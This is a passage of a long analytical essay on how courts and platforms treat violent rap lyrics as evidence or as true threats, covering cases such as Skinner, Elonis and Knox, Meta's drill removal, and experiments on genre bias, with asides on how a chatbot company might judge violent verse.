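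A defendant's use of drug slang in his lyrics is relevant to whether he knew he was carrying drugs, but it is weak evidence. Plenty of people who have never sold drugs know from listening to rap that a "key" is a kilogram. If, for example, 90% of couriers who know what they are carrying also know the slang, and 60% of unwitting couriers do, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. The jury has also heard a man accused of drug dealing call himself the biggest dope dealer in town, and must treat that line only as evidence that he knows the slang.

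In *United States v. Jordan* (2024), a federal trial judge in New York rejected *Foster*'s reasoning, holding that general knowledge of the drug trade doesn't connect a song to a particular crime. But *Foster* remains influential. Campbell and Blaisus note that courts have cited it more than a hundred times.

### Skinner and the thirteen pages

The leading case on the other side is *State v. Skinner* (2014), in which LaVecchia wrote for a unanimous New Jersey Supreme Court. Courts in Maryland, Massachusetts and Washington have since adopted its test.

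In November 2005, somebody shot Lamont Peterson seven times. On the way to the hospital, Peterson told an officer that the gunman was Vonte Skinner, who sold drugs for the same man as Peterson. Skinner eventually admitted he had arranged a drug deal with Peterson that night, but said he ran when he heard shots. In the car he left behind, police found three notebooks of violent lyrics, many in the voice of a speaker called "Real Threat". Skinner had the word "Threat" tattooed on his arm.

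The first jury couldn't agree. At the second trial, a detective read the lyrics aloud without interruption, and his reading fills thirteen pages of the transcript. The lyrics described drive-by shootings, brains in a man's lap, and rape, although the case involved no violence against women. The prosecution didn't explain any of the slang. The jury convicted Skinner of attempted murder, and the judge sentenced him to thirty years.

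Prosecutors said the lyrics showed Skinner's motive and his willingness to use violence, but they never claimed that any verse described the shooting of Peterson. "Willingness to use violence" is hard to distinguish from bad character, and the rules forbid arguing from bad character. Peterson had already given evidence of motive by testifying that he owed their boss money and that Skinner was the group's "muscle". His seven bullet wounds were ample evidence of an intent to kill. The intermediate appeal court concluded that the lyrics did little except make Peterson more believable.

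The state's Attorney General argued that violent rap was unlikely to inflame a jury because it was a multi-million-dollar industry. That could be true of some jurors. But the argument also undermines the prosecution's case, since the more common such lyrics are, the less they reveal about anyone who writes them.

LaVecchia held that lyrics and other fictional writing about crime are not proper evidence unless there is "a strong nexus between the specific details" of the work and the circumstances of the charged crime. Even then, the lyrics' value as proof must outweigh their apparent prejudice. Trial judges should check whether other evidence could prove the same point, and should cut anything irrelevant and inflammatory. The court ordered a new trial without deciding whether Skinner was the gunman.

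The court observes that nobody assumes Bob Marley shot a sheriff or that Edgar Allan Poe buried a man under his floorboards. The *Foster* court also mentions Poe, as someone whose fiction shows what he knew about medieval torture devices. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because *Foster* concerns what an author knows, while the other ruling concerns what he did or wanted to do.

*Skinner* is harder to reconcile with the same court's earlier ruling in *State v. Koskovich* (2001). The defendant lured two pizza delivery men to an abandoned house and shot them dead, for no apparent reason. Police found a few lines about killing people in a notebook in his bedroom, and the court allowed the lines as evidence that he wanted the thrill of killing. LaVecchia distinguishes the cases by pointing out that Koskovich's crime was otherwise inexplicable and that the other evidence against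 him was overwhelming. Those points explain why the prosecution needed the lyrics and why allowing them may have done little harm, but they don't tie a vague line about killing people any more closely to that particular crime.

The test also has a large exception, which LaVecchia put in a footnote. If a lyric directly proves the crime, for example by admitting it or by including details that aren't generally known, the judge applies only the ordinary rules on relevance and prejudice. Setting C, with its jammed gun and oranges, would probably fall under this exception.

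### The nexus test as a likelihood ratio

The nexus test can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which compares how likely guilty and innocent authors are to write a detail that matches the crime. For a stock detail such as the slow car, the ratio is near 1. Five more such matches add little evidence, because the product of six ratios near 1 is also near 1.

The oranges are much stronger evidence. Suppose that 1 in 10 people who had shot the man would mention them in a verse, and that 1 in 100,000 innocent writers who knew nothing about the case would invent dropped oranges. The ratio is 10,000. Now suppose word of the oranges has spread. If 1 in 50 of the innocent people whom police might suspect has heard about them, and 1 in 10 of those would use them in a verse, then about 1 in 500 innocent writers would produce the detail, and the ratio drops to 50.

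If the rest of the evidence put the odds of guilt at 1 to 20, a ratio of 50 would raise the probability of guilt to about 71%, well short of the 95% that Pollanen associates with proof beyond reasonable doubt. A ratio of 10,000 would raise it to 99.8%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an investigator should find out who else knew about the oranges before treating the verse as a confession.

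A verse written before a shooting might announce a plan, but it can't recount what happened. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.J. court* (2014) reported that Skinner wrote his lyrics at least four years before the shooting. The court's opinion says only that many of them were much older than the crime, but even so, those lyrics could not have been confessions to it.

Courts have paid less attention to how many verses the police searched. In 2023, prosecutors planned to introduce 55 songs by the rapper YNW Melly at his murder retrial. If each of 55 songs had a 1% chance of matching some detail of a crime by luck, there would be a 42% chance of at least one match. A jury that hears only the matching song will give the match too much weight, so a defence lawyer should ask how many songs didn't match.

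### Close matches and loose ones

Kentucky's *Greene v. Commonwealth* (2006) is the standard example of lyrics that closely match the crime. Dennis Greene cut his wife's throat with a kitchen knife. Days later he filmed himself rapping that she had made him mad and he had taken her life, and he gave his own name in the song. He didn't deny killing her but argued extreme emotional disturbance, and the court allowed the video as evidence of his state of mind and premeditation.

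The song is clearly about the killing, but not every line has to be accurate. Greene raps that he cut her neck with a sword, so he changed at least one fact. He also raps that he knew what he was going to do when he got home. That line mattered most for premeditation, but it could be either an honest account of a plan or a boast he added afterwards. A strong nexus between a song and a crime is much better evidence of which event the song is about than of what its author was thinking at the time.

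In *United States v. Stuckey* (2007), the lyrics described shooting informers, wrapping them in blankets and dumping the bodies in the street. The government accused Stuckey of doing exactly that, and the appeal court found the lyrics relevant. Killing informers is a stock theme, so most of the lyrics' value as evidence must come from the detail about the blankets. By contrast, in *Brooks v. State* (2005), Mississippi's highest court rejected lyrics about murder with a gun because the defendant's alleged weapon was a meat fork.

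Maryland's highest court adopted the nexus test in *Montague v. State* (2020) and found that Montague's lyrics passed it. His song came out while he was awaiting trial and contained warnings against "snitching", which the court thought made his guilt more probable. It also held that the closer the match between lyrics and crime, the smaller the danger of unfair prejudice. A close match does reduce the risk that jurors will give the lyrics more weight than they deserve as evidence, but it doesn't reduce the risk that gory lyrics will turn jurors against the defendant.

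One of the *Montague* judges dissented, arguing that the lyrics were too generic to prove much. The test gives no way to measure a "strong nexus", so two judges can apply it to the same lines and reach opposite results. Judges using a likelihood ratio would still disagree, but each would have to say how often an innocent rapper writes such a line.

Texas's highest criminal court overturned a conviction in *Hart v. State* (2024) because prosecutors had shown the jury rap videos. "We don't convict people for murder simply because they have written lyrics about murder," the court wrote, quoting *Stuckey*, a case in which the lyrics had been admitted as evidence. The Texas judges added that listening or lip-syncing to lyrics proves nothing about a person's character. The prosecution had offered nothing to connect the songs with the crime or with Hart's character outside the performance.

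Georgia's Supreme Court reached a similar result the same year in *Baker v. State*. Baker did not rap, but months before the murder he had danced and waved a gun at the camera in someone else's video. The prosecution introduced the video for limited purposes, such as identifying him and showing that he had access to guns. In closing, the prosecutor told the jury that gun violence was "all they know". The court ordered a new trial because the only real link between the video and the murder was the idea that Baker was a violent man.

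### The argument between prosecutors and critics

Dennis (2007), an early and influential critique, begins with two training texts for prosecutors, one by an FBI intelligence analyst and the other by a Los Angeles prosecutor. Both texts encouraged using defendants' lyrics at trial.

Prosecutors have a real argument, because some rappers do write about crimes they committed. In *Daniels v. Lewis*, the defendant admitted that at least half of the lyrics at issue related to the charged crimes. In *United States v. Carpenter*, a song mentioned someone called "Drugby", and the defendant had texted a picture of white powder on a scale to a contact saved under that name. An investigator who refused on principle to read lyrics would miss such links. Campbell and Blaisus add that rap videos often show real places, people and objects, and that some defendants have used songs to frighten witnesses.

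Dennis objects that courts wrongly assume that anybody can interpret rap, that its words are literal, and that rappers give truthful accounts of their own lives. Lerner, who teaches law at the University of California, Irvine, argues that rap evidence is really character evidence, and that prosecutors sometimes say so openly. The closing speech in *Baker* is an example. Critics also argue that using rap as evidence brings racial bias into trials. Several experiments have found that people judge the same violent words more harshly when they think the words are rap.

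The two sides are partly talking about different lyrics. The police checked the name "Drugby", but most of the lyrics Skinner's jury heard contained nothing anyone could check. In *People v. Coneal* (2019), a California appeal court held that lyrics have minimal value as evidence that what they say is true unless there is some method for telling real events from invented ones.

Courts also have to decide who may explain the lyrics to a jury. Prosecutors have often relied on police officers, and many judges have let the officers testify without asking much about their knowledge of rap. Massachusetts's highest court ruled in 2012 that an officer's expertise in gangs doesn't by itself qualify him to interpret lyrics. Defendants now call their own experts. In *United States v. Herron* (2014), a federal judge allowed a professor of Africana studies to explain the genre's history and conventions,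 as long as he didn't tell the jury whether to believe the songs.

### Famous cases and missing ones

In November 2023, the judge in the racketeering case against Young Thug ruled that prosecutors could use some of his lyrics as evidence. The rapper pleaded guilty to several charges in October 2024 and left jail on probation. No jury reached a verdict on him, so the case is little help in judging how much the lyrics proved.

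In 2009, after a Texas jury convicted James Broadnax of murder, prosecutors gave the jurors his handwritten lyrics at sentencing. The jurors chose death over life without parole. In March 2026, Travis Scott and other rappers told the US Supreme Court that this use of lyrics was unconstitutional.

Texas juries in death penalty cases have to predict whether the defendant will be violent again. Broadnax's sentencing is therefore unusually similar to a company reading a user's verse, since both involve using lyrics to predict what someone will do. The nexus test is little help with such predictions, because the crime hasn't happened and there are no details for the lyrics to match.

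By April 2026, prosecutors had used rap lyrics in at least 826 American cases, 33 of which ended in death sentences. In England and Wales, researchers counted 252 defendants in cases with rap evidence between 2020 and 2023. These counts depend heavily on how researchers search. Campbell and Blaisus cite one American study by Lutes and colleagues for two totals, 160 instances from 2012 to 2019 and 211 cases from 2012 to 2017. Only 16 of the 211 cases involved criminal threats, so in the great majority, prosecutors used lyrics to prove something else.

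None of these figures measures how often a violent lyric is true. They cover people the police already suspected for other reasons and leave out the many rappers nobody investigated. Published rulings are an even narrower sample. Most come from appeals by convicted defendants, because prosecutors generally can't appeal an acquittal and a guilty plea usually ends the dispute over the lyrics.

An appeal court asks only whether the trial judge's decision to admit the lyrics was unreasonable, and it can uphold a conviction even after finding a mistake if the other evidence was strong enough. Its ruling therefore doesn't show that the lyrics were true. The jury's verdict doesn't show this either, because jurors don't say which lines they believed. Daniels's admission about his own lyrics is valuable partly because such admissions are rare. To measure how well the nexus test works, researchers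 would also need verses by suspects whom the police later cleared, and would have to count how many matched the crime anyway.

### Statutes

In 2022, California became the first state to pass a law on the use of "creative expression" as evidence, AB 2799. Judges must treat such work as having minimal value as a truthful account unless its author made it near the time of the crime, it is sufficiently similar to the crime, or it includes details that weren't public. They must also consider whether jurors will treat the work as proof of a violent character and whether it will bring racial bias into the trial. If either side offers credible testimony about the genre or research on bias, the judge must consider that too.

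The word "or" makes the first part easier for prosecutors to satisfy. A stock verse about a drive-by shooting that a rapper wrote the day after one is both close in time and similar, yet its likelihood ratio may be barely above 1. Only the condition about non-public details separates setting C from ordinary rap.

*People v. Hands* (2025) was an early test. The defendant livestreamed himself pointing a gun at the camera while singing along to two songs about finding and killing a rival. About thirty minutes later he shot four people in a park, which he said was self-defence. The appeal court held that the limit on "literal truth" didn't apply because prosecutors had offered the video to show intent. The result seems right, since singing about killing a rival while pointing a gun, so soon before the shooting, makes self-defence less plausible. But the reasoning could weaken the law considerably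 if prosecutors can avoid its main limit by offering lyrics as evidence of intent rather than as a confession. The legislature had specifically warned that proving motive or intent isn't enough to justify admitting lyrics that carry a substantial risk of unfair prejudice.

Louisiana's law mostly adds a requirement that prosecutors give advance notice. A New York bill, which passed the state senate but not the assembly, would have gone much further by requiring prosecutors to show by clear and convincing evidence that a work had a literal meaning and referred to the specific facts of the crime. Campbell and Blaisus object that Greene's song might have failed this test because of the word "sword". They also oppose a New Jersey proposal for a complete ban because it could protect a defendant who threatens a witness in verse.

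Their examples are persuasive against a total ban but less so against a strong presumption against admitting lyrics, because *Greene* is an exceptional case and *Skinner* is closer to what worries the critics. It might be worth occasionally excluding a song like Greene's, in a trial where nobody disputed who did the killing, to keep thirteen pages of unrelated violent lyrics away from other juries. That depends on how many cases of each kind there are, which nobody has counted.

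### Fourteen questions for a judge

Instead of a new statute, Campbell and Blaisus propose questions that judges can already ask under the existing rules. The first eight concern the value of the lyrics as proof, and the last six concern prejudice. The wording here is simplified:

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Is the lyric itself the alleged crime, or evidence of another one? | Free-speech law is central only to the first kind of case |
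| What is it supposed to prove? | In *Bey*, it proved nothing in dispute |
| Who created it? | In *United States v. Gamory*, the singer wasn't the defendant |
| When? | Skinner wrote many of his verses long before the shooting |
| In what context? | Rappers who want to sell records have reasons to exaggerate |
| What does it mean to the writer or the recipient? | A literal reading may miss slang and coded references |
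| How closely does it resemble the crime? | A gun in a song doesn't match a meat fork |
| Does other evidence already make the point? | Peterson had already explained the motive |
| How will the prosecution use it? | In *Baker*, the stated purpose and the closing speech were very different |
| How does it depict the defendant? | A line about carrying a gun for protection is milder than a song about hunting rivals |
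| Is it bigoted or offensive? | Jurors may punish the language |
| What has research found about prejudice? | Some studies are old, or tested people unlike the local jurors |
| Would a shorter extract do? | The judge can cut the rest |
| Would an instruction to the jury help? | Massachusetts's highest court faulted a trial judge for giving none |

They warn judges against using the questions as a checklist, since some will matter much more than others in a given case. They also don't assign weights to the questions, so a judge who answers all fourteen still has to decide how much each answer should count.

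A company reviewing a flagged chat could ask several of these questions, especially what exactly the verse is supposed to show. The question about resemblance usually won't help, because there is no crime yet to compare the verse with, as at Broadnax's sentencing.

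## Rulings on verse treated as a threat

Prosecutors can also charge a writer over the verse itself. Suppose the user in setting B finishes his verse, which includes his former partner's name and parking spot, and sends it to her. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that he has shot anybody, so it doesn't need to link the verse to a past crime. The court asks what the message conveyed to her and what he knew about how she would take it.

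### What makes a threat a true threat

American free-speech law does not protect *true threats*, statements that convey a serious intention to commit unlawful violence. The phrase comes from *Watts v. United States* (1969), in which the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a young man who had said at a protest that if the army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. His listeners had laughed, and the Court treated the remark as political hyperbole.

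In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), a case about cross burning, the court explained that a person can make a true threat without intending to carry it out. The law punishes threats partly because of the fear they cause, and a bluff can be as frightening as a plan. A true threat is therefore different from real intent, and either can exist without the other:

| The user in setting B | Sends her the verse | Shows it to nobody |
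|---|---|---|
| Plans to shoot her | A threat, and he means it | Real intent, but no threat |
| Has no such plan | Still a threat, if he knows it will frighten her | Neither |

Threat law is about people who send the verse, regardless of their plans, but a company deciding whether to call the police is mostly worried about people who plan a shooting, even if they send nothing.

### How much the author has to know

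After his wife left him, Anthony Elonis began posting violent lyrics on Facebook under the name "Tone Dougie". The lyrics were about his wife, his co-workers, a kindergarten class and the police, and he often added that they were "fictitious". His wife obtained a court order to keep him away. He then posted a verse in which he asked whether the order, when folded, was thick enough to stop a bullet. He also rewrote a comedy sketch about whether it is legal to talk of killing the president, replacing the president with his wife and adding a diagram of her house.

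The trial judge told the jurors to ask whether a reasonable person would foresee that readers would take Elonis's posts as threats, and they convicted him. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the Court that the instruction allowed the jury to punish Elonis for carelessness about how he sounded. Proof that he meant to threaten people, or knew they would read the posts as threats, would have been enough. The Court did not decide whether recklessness would also be enough.

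Justice Alito, who agreed only in part, thought that listeners are unlikely to hear a real threat in songs performed for an audience, but that posts aimed at a particular victim are different. He reasoned that people could otherwise escape punishment by putting their threats in verse. Elonis's wife had given the jury a better reason to doubt that his posts were just lyrics. She testified that he rarely listened to rap and that she had never seen him write a lyric in seven years of marriage, which a reader could not have learned from the posts alone.

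In 2016 the federal appeals court upheld Elonis's convictions again. It found overwhelming evidence that he knew people would take his posts as threats, so the faulty jury instruction had made no difference. The Supreme Court had changed what prosecutors must prove, but it had not found his lyrics harmless.

In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the state must prove a speaker was at least reckless to punish him for making a threat. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening new accounts whenever she blocked him. Justice Kagan wrote that a threat depends on "what the statement conveys" to the person receiving it. But the court also required proof of the speaker's state of mind, because people afraid of misjudging their audience would otherwise withhold lawful speech too. According to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's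 Criminal Case Compendium*, a person is reckless under this standard if he consciously disregards a substantial risk that others will take his words as threatening violence.

Justice Sotomayor would have preferred to leave the general question undecided, but she thought only intentional threats should count. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, interprets this to mean that the speaker must either want to threaten someone or know that he is doing so.

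A rapper can therefore be guilty of making a threat if he saw that someone might take his song as one and posted it anyway, but not if that never occurred to him, even if the song terrified somebody. A disclaimer such as "this is fictitious" is ambiguous evidence, because it may reassure readers but can also show that the author expected some of them to be alarmed.

### A poem and a rap song

In March 2001, a fifteen-year-old known in court as George T. gave poems to two girls at his new high school in California. One poem, "Faces", was labeled "Dark Poetry". Its speaker hides his evil behind a happy face and says, "I can be the next kid to bring guns to kill students." Less than two weeks earlier, a student at another Californian school had shot and killed two others. One of the girls was frightened and told a teacher. The school expelled George, and a juvenile court found that he had made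 criminal threats.

Moreno (2004) wrote the California Supreme Court's opinion in *People v. George T*, which overturned that finding. The poem was ambiguous, and the way George had handed it out didn't clarify it. Los Angeles Times' *Teen's Poem Not a Threat, Justices Rule* reports that the court stressed the word "can", since a speaker who says he could kill students hasn't said he will. The court also found no incriminating circumstances. Student Press Law Center's *Student poet's felony conviction overturned* (2004) reports that the novelist Michael Chabon had told the judges in a supporting brief that "Faces" belonged to a tradition of dark or confessional poetry.

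George did not present the "I" of the poem as an invented character. In a note with the poems, he told one of the girls that they described him and his feelings. He won even though the speaker was in some sense himself, because confessing dark feelings is not a threat.

In 2012, Jamal Knox and his friend Rashee Beasley were awaiting trial in Pittsburgh when they recorded a rap video about killing the two officers who had arrested them. Police had stopped Knox's car and found drugs and a loaded gun. Quimbee's *Commonwealth v. Knox* notes that the two officers were due to testify against the men.

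In the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Commonwealth v. Knox* (2018), Chief Justice Saylor found Knox's rap lyrics threatening and "highly personalized" and upheld his convictions for terroristic threats and witness intimidation. The song names two police officers and includes a line about a rusty knife. Knox also raps, "your shift over at 3", then threatens the place where an officer sleeps. ABA Journal's *Rap song that threatened police officers is not protected speech* reports that the song also suggests the rappers know who a confidential informant is and plan to murder an informant. Wecht (2018) dissented in part but agreed that Knox had meant to convey a threat.

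The facts of the two cases differ in many ways at once:

| | George T. | Knox |
|---|---|---|
| Named targets | None, only "students" | Two officers |
| Private knowledge | None | When a shift ended, and supposedly who an informant was |
| Audience | Two classmates, by hand | Anyone online |
| Prior dealings | He was new and barely knew the girls | The officers had arrested him and would testify |
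| Artistic setting | Poems labelled "Dark Poetry" | A music video |
| Wording | "I can be" | "I'ma" |

Names and prior dealings probably mattered most to the results. Knox had an obvious reason to want the two officers frightened before his trial, and George had no comparable reason to frighten the girls. The artistic setting can't explain the results, because Knox's video was at least as recognisably art as the pages George handed out. The directness of the delivery can't explain them either, because George gave the girls the poem himself, while *PA Supreme Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge to Witness Intimidation Conviction* notes that there was no evidence that Knox and Beasley had sent the officers their video.

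We can't tell from two cases how much each fact mattered, especially since the courts applied different statutes. California's statute required a threat so unequivocal and specific that it conveyed an immediate prospect of violence, which was hard to find in a poem about what somebody could do.

The rapper Killer Mike joined scholars and other artists in asking the US Supreme Court to hear Knox's appeal. Render and Nielson (2019) argued in *Brief of Amici Curiae* that even casual listeners would recognise Knox's song as a tribute to the group N.W.A., whose 1988 protest song about the police had the same title. The court declined the case. Render and Nielson were probably right about the tribute, but a tribute can also be a threat, and Knox's song, unlike N.W.A.'s, named two officers who were about to testify against him.

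The threat also caused harm without any attack. According to *Pennsylvania v. Knox* (2024), one officer testified that the song was among his reasons for leaving the Pittsburgh force, and the other received time off and a security detail. A model that helps polish such a verse could contribute to this kind of harm even if the user never intends to physically hurt anyone.

### A threat nobody sent

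In July 2007 a gun dealer told federal agents he was worried that Olutosin Oduwole, a student at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, was trying to buy four handguns for someone else. Later that month, campus police searched Oduwole's car before towing it and found a sheet of paper. On it he had written a demand for $50,000 through PayPal and a promise of a "murderous rampage" like the one at Virginia Tech, where a student had killed 32 people that April. Nobody had received the message. Officers also found a pistol in his flat.

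Oduwole said he was writing rap lyrics. At his 2011 trial, the criminologist Charis Kubrin testified that Oduwole's notebooks clearly belonged to an aspiring rapper, since they contained songs, lists and career plans. According to Shaw Local (2011), the prosecutor replied that he needed to show only one "substantial step" towards making a threat, and that there had been several. The jury convicted Oduwole of attempting to make a terrorist threat, and the judge sentenced him to five years.

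The appeal court reversed Oduwole's felony conviction in 2013. Officers had admitted that nobody could read the note from outside the car and they had found no envelopes or stamps, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Terrorism Threat Conviction Of SIUE Student Thrown Out*. Justice Cates considered Oduwole's acts "much closer to preparation" than to committing the crime, as quoted by Courthouse News. The Illinois Supreme Court let the reversal stand. Oduwole hadn't appealed his separate conviction for keeping a weapon on campus.

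The missing envelope mattered because the state had charged Oduwole with trying to threaten people. It would matter much less in judging whether he was planning a shooting, since he could do that without sending a threat. Kubrin's evidence makes it plausible that the note was lyrics, although PayPal demands are hardly common in rap. His attempt to buy four guns is more worrying than any of this, and a moderator who had seen only the note would not have known about it.

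### The drill track Meta removed

Social media companies have also had to judge violent verse. In January 2022, a small Instagram account posted 21 seconds of "Secrets Not Safe", a new track by the London rapper Chinx (OS). The track is *drill*, a style of rap popular with young Black people in Britain, in which performers describe local street conflicts in violent detail and boast about their part in them. In the clip, Chinx raps that he once showed one man the gun that somebody used to shoot another, and he talks about firing into a crowd.

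London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta, which owns Instagram, to review every post containing the track. The police told Meta about gang killings and warned that the track could provoke revenge, but they didn't claim that it broke any law.

Meta's rules on violence had no exception for art. To call a post a *veiled threat*, Meta's specialists had to find a primary signal, such as a reference to past violence, and a secondary signal, such as confirmation from local experts or the apparent target that the post is threatening. In the clip, they found a reference to a 2017 shooting and an intention to "respond further". The police supplied the confirmation, and Meta removed the clip.

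A mistake at Meta allowed the user to appeal, and an ordinary moderator restored the clip. Eight days later, after a second police request, the specialists removed it again. Meta took the track down from 52 other posts by hand, and its software removed another 112. Chinx's own account was among those affected, and Meta later deleted it permanently.

In *UK drill music* (2022), the Oversight Board, an outside body that can overrule Meta on individual posts, reversed Meta's decision. The Board agreed that the lyrics referred to a real shooting, but found too little evidence of present danger. Because the shooting had happened five years earlier, more evidence was needed to treat the song as a threat. The Board suggested evidence that the artist's earlier lyrics had led to violence, or a report from the supposed target that he felt endangered. It also thought Meta should have given weight to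 the bravado that is normal in drill. Experts had told the Board that reading lyrics line by line for evidence of past crimes or future harm is notoriously inaccurate.

Meta had also misunderstood the slang. It read "mash" as cannabis and "bun" as high, so it took the most incriminating line in the verse to be about someone getting high. The Board's experts read the words as "gun" and "shot". Meta still concluded that the clip was a threat, which suggests that the police's account mattered more to its decision than the lyrics did.

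The Board's strongest objection was that the police had both reported the song and provided the local knowledge that Meta used to judge it. Two signals from the same source are much weaker evidence than two independent ones. The Board's observation that the full track had stayed on streaming services without any known violence is less persuasive, because violence is rare enough that even most dangerous songs would probably not lead to any.

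The police also had a different worry here than in *Knox*. A taunt that isn't a threat can still get somebody killed if the rival it mocks retaliates. The author's plans then hardly matter, and he may be the victim.

The Board filed a freedom of information request to find out how often the police did this. After correcting its first answer, the force reported 992 requests to social media and streaming companies about music between June 2021 and May 2022, all about drill. The companies removed content in 879 cases, or 89%. Meta received 28 of the requests and acted on 24. Platforms usually agreed with the police, but the removal rate doesn't establish that they were right to. In this case, Meta relied mainly on what the police had told it.

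Since December 2023, the Metropolitan Police referral team has reviewed only videos sent by colleagues elsewhere in the force and no longer searches for them itself, a change made partly on legal advice. The force's procedure in effect from June 2025 describes the material as usually legal and leaves removal to the platforms. Officers treat suspected gang links, earlier violence between the groups and provocative language as reasons to judge content harmful.

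The number of requests seems to have fallen as well. In the Metropolitan Police's *Freedom of information request reference no*, a 2025 reply about drill and rap videos on YouTube, the force gave these figures:

| Period | Referred to YouTube | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 to March 2021 | 101 | 99 |
| April 2021 to March 2022 | 148 | 133 |
| April 2022 to March 2023 | 367 | 315 |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 292 | 264 |
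| April to December 2024 | 68 | 68 |

DJ Mag's *Police are taking down more UK drill and rap videos than ever* cites an earlier release from the same force, which listed 1,825 requests to YouTube in a single year, about five times the highest figure in the table. The two releases may count different things, but the gap is too large to treat the totals as settled.

The Oversight Board asked Meta to let users appeal when Meta's specialists remove a post. Meta's *Expanding User Appeals to the Oversight Board*, last updated in February 2025, tracks the company's response to that recommendation.

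### Text that only a model reads

A verse typed only to a chatbot has no human recipient who could report fear or change their routine in response, but it may still reveal what the user is planning. As of early December 2026, no published ruling appears to have decided whether such text can be a true threat.

The closest rulings concern private work that someone else took out of the house. In *Porter v. Ascension Parish School Board* (2004), a boy had drawn an attack on his school and left the drawing in a closet for two years, until his younger brother took the sketchpad to school. A federal appeals court held that the drawing was not a true threat because the boy had never meant to communicate it. In *Doe v. Pulaski County* (2002), another federal appeals court held that a boy's violent letter about a former girlfriend was a true threat. The boy said he had modelled the letter on rap songs,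 and a friend took it and gave it to her. The court found that he had communicated it because he had let the friend read it and had talked to the girl about its contents. Both cases concerned school discipline and predate *Counterman*. By their logic, a user who types a verse and shows it to nobody is closer to the boy in *Porter*.

Staff at the AI company may read what the software flags, which complicates this. Dellinger (2026), in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'*, reports that Florida prosecutors charged a woman with making written threats in messages to the chatbot Claude, which she said she used like a "diary". Florida's statute covers threats sent in a way that another person may view. A prosecutor could argue that a user who knows about human review has an audience. The defence could answer that hardly anybody thinks of reviewers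 as an audience. If the prosecutor's argument succeeded, a company could turn private writing into a threat by warning users that its staff might read it, which seems a strange result.

A user may also try to send a threat and fail. California recognises attempted criminal threats, which FindLaw explains can include a message that never reaches its victim because of circumstances outside the writer's control. If a user told a model with access to his email to send the verse to his former partner, and a filter blocked it, he might have attempted a threat. If he left the verse in the chat, his case would be closer to that of Oduwole, who had no envelope.

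In a role-play case, prosecutors charged a man named Burger over statements he made on the gaming platform Roblox while playing a character in a virtual church. The character spoke of martyrdom and of taking many people with him. Prosecutors argued that there was no "avatar" exception for threats. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reports that the judge dismissed the indictment because the government had to show a substantial risk that other players would take the words as a threat, and everyone taking part understood the game as fiction.

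The government had also cited a record of Burger's typing, captured by software his uncle had installed, in which he wrote that he wanted to attack the police in Austin, Texas. If the record is accurate, it is evidence of what he wanted to do, but it doesn't show how the other players understood his character. A company with the same record would have had good reason to worry, even though the role-play was not a crime. One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a speaker may be dangerous even when a court finds that his words were not a threat.

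Court rulings give a company useful clues but no ready-made test. Names, private knowledge and prior dealings in a chat can help distinguish a real plan or threat from a song or poem. But the chat doesn't show a recipient's reaction or most of the author's history, and a moderator can't question people who know the author, such as Elonis's wife, about whether he has ever liked rap.

A model can ask who will read the verse. If the user in setting B says he is sending it to his former partner, the model should stop helping with the rhymes, because the verse could frighten her whether or not he owns a gun. He could lie and say it is for an album, but the model can still decline to put details about her in the song.

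## Experiments on how people read violent lyrics

Judges who exclude lyrics in these rulings expect jurors to take them too literally or to think worse of whoever wrote them. Since the 1990s, a few psychologists and criminologists have tested that expectation, usually by giving people a violent lyric and changing one thing about it, such as the name of the genre.

### One song under two labels

The psychologist Carrie Fried published early versions of this experiment in 1996 and 1999. She took eight lines from "Bad Man's Blunder", a 1960 song by the folk group the Kingston Trio. Its speaker, about as calm as the man in the example verse, shoots a deputy because he is feeling mean, strolls home and goes to bed with the pistol under his head. Fried told some readers that the lines came from a rap song and others that they came from a country song.

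The participants in the 1999 paper were people recruited in malls, coffee houses and similar places in one south-western American city. *The Threatening Nature of “Rap” Music* (Dunbar, Kubrin and Scurich, 2016) reports that readers who thought they were reading a rap song answered every question more negatively. The questions covered how offensive and threatening the song was, whether it should be regulated, and whether it would incite violence.

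In this design, everyone reads the same lyrics, but each reader is randomly told that they are rap or country. If the two groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the label caused the difference. Rap lyrics may be nastier than country lyrics in general, but that can't explain why readers judge the same words more harshly when they are labelled rap.

Dunbar, Kubrin and Scurich repeated the experiment almost twenty years later, with paid participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. Readers rated 14 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). Some were about how offensive the song was, some about whether it needed warnings or bans, and three about *literality*, meaning how far the song described the writer's own life.

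A second study used six lines about a fist fight from Johnny Cash's "A Boy Named Sue". The researchers had first shown those lines without a label to 35 other people, of whom 12 guessed country and seven guessed rap, so the style was only a weak clue to the genre. The third study used the Kingston Trio lyrics again. This time the researchers added a group who got no genre label, and they told readers whether the songwriter was Black or white.

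The table gives the effect of the rap label as *d*, the difference between the groups divided by the usual spread among readers:

| Study | Readers | Overall reaction | Need for regulation | Literality | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Kingston Trio | 126 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.36 | Not significant |
| 2, Johnny Cash | 231 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | Not significant |
| 3, Kingston Trio, race stated | 314 | 0.31 | 0.30 | Not significant | 0.36 |

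These effects are fairly small. A *d* of 0.35 means that if you picked one reader at random from each group, the one shown the rap label would give the harsher rating about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

The paper's results are less consistent than its abstract implies. The abstract lists offensiveness among the effects in the first study, but the difference was small enough to be chance in both the first and second studies. The effect on literality disappeared in the third. The researchers suggest that readers who knew the songwriter's race avoided judgements about him that might look racist, which is possible but untested. The overall reaction went in the same direction in all three studies, with p-values of 0.043, 0.015 and 0.03 against the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size.

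Readers in the first study took the lyrics more literally under the rap label only in a relative sense. On a scale where 5 is neutral, they rated the claim that the lyrics came from the songwriter's real experience at 2.48 under the country label and 3.15 under the rap label. Both groups, on average, thought the writer had not lived the story, but the rap group was less sure. The two groups gave nearly the same ratings to a separate statement that the story was not made up.

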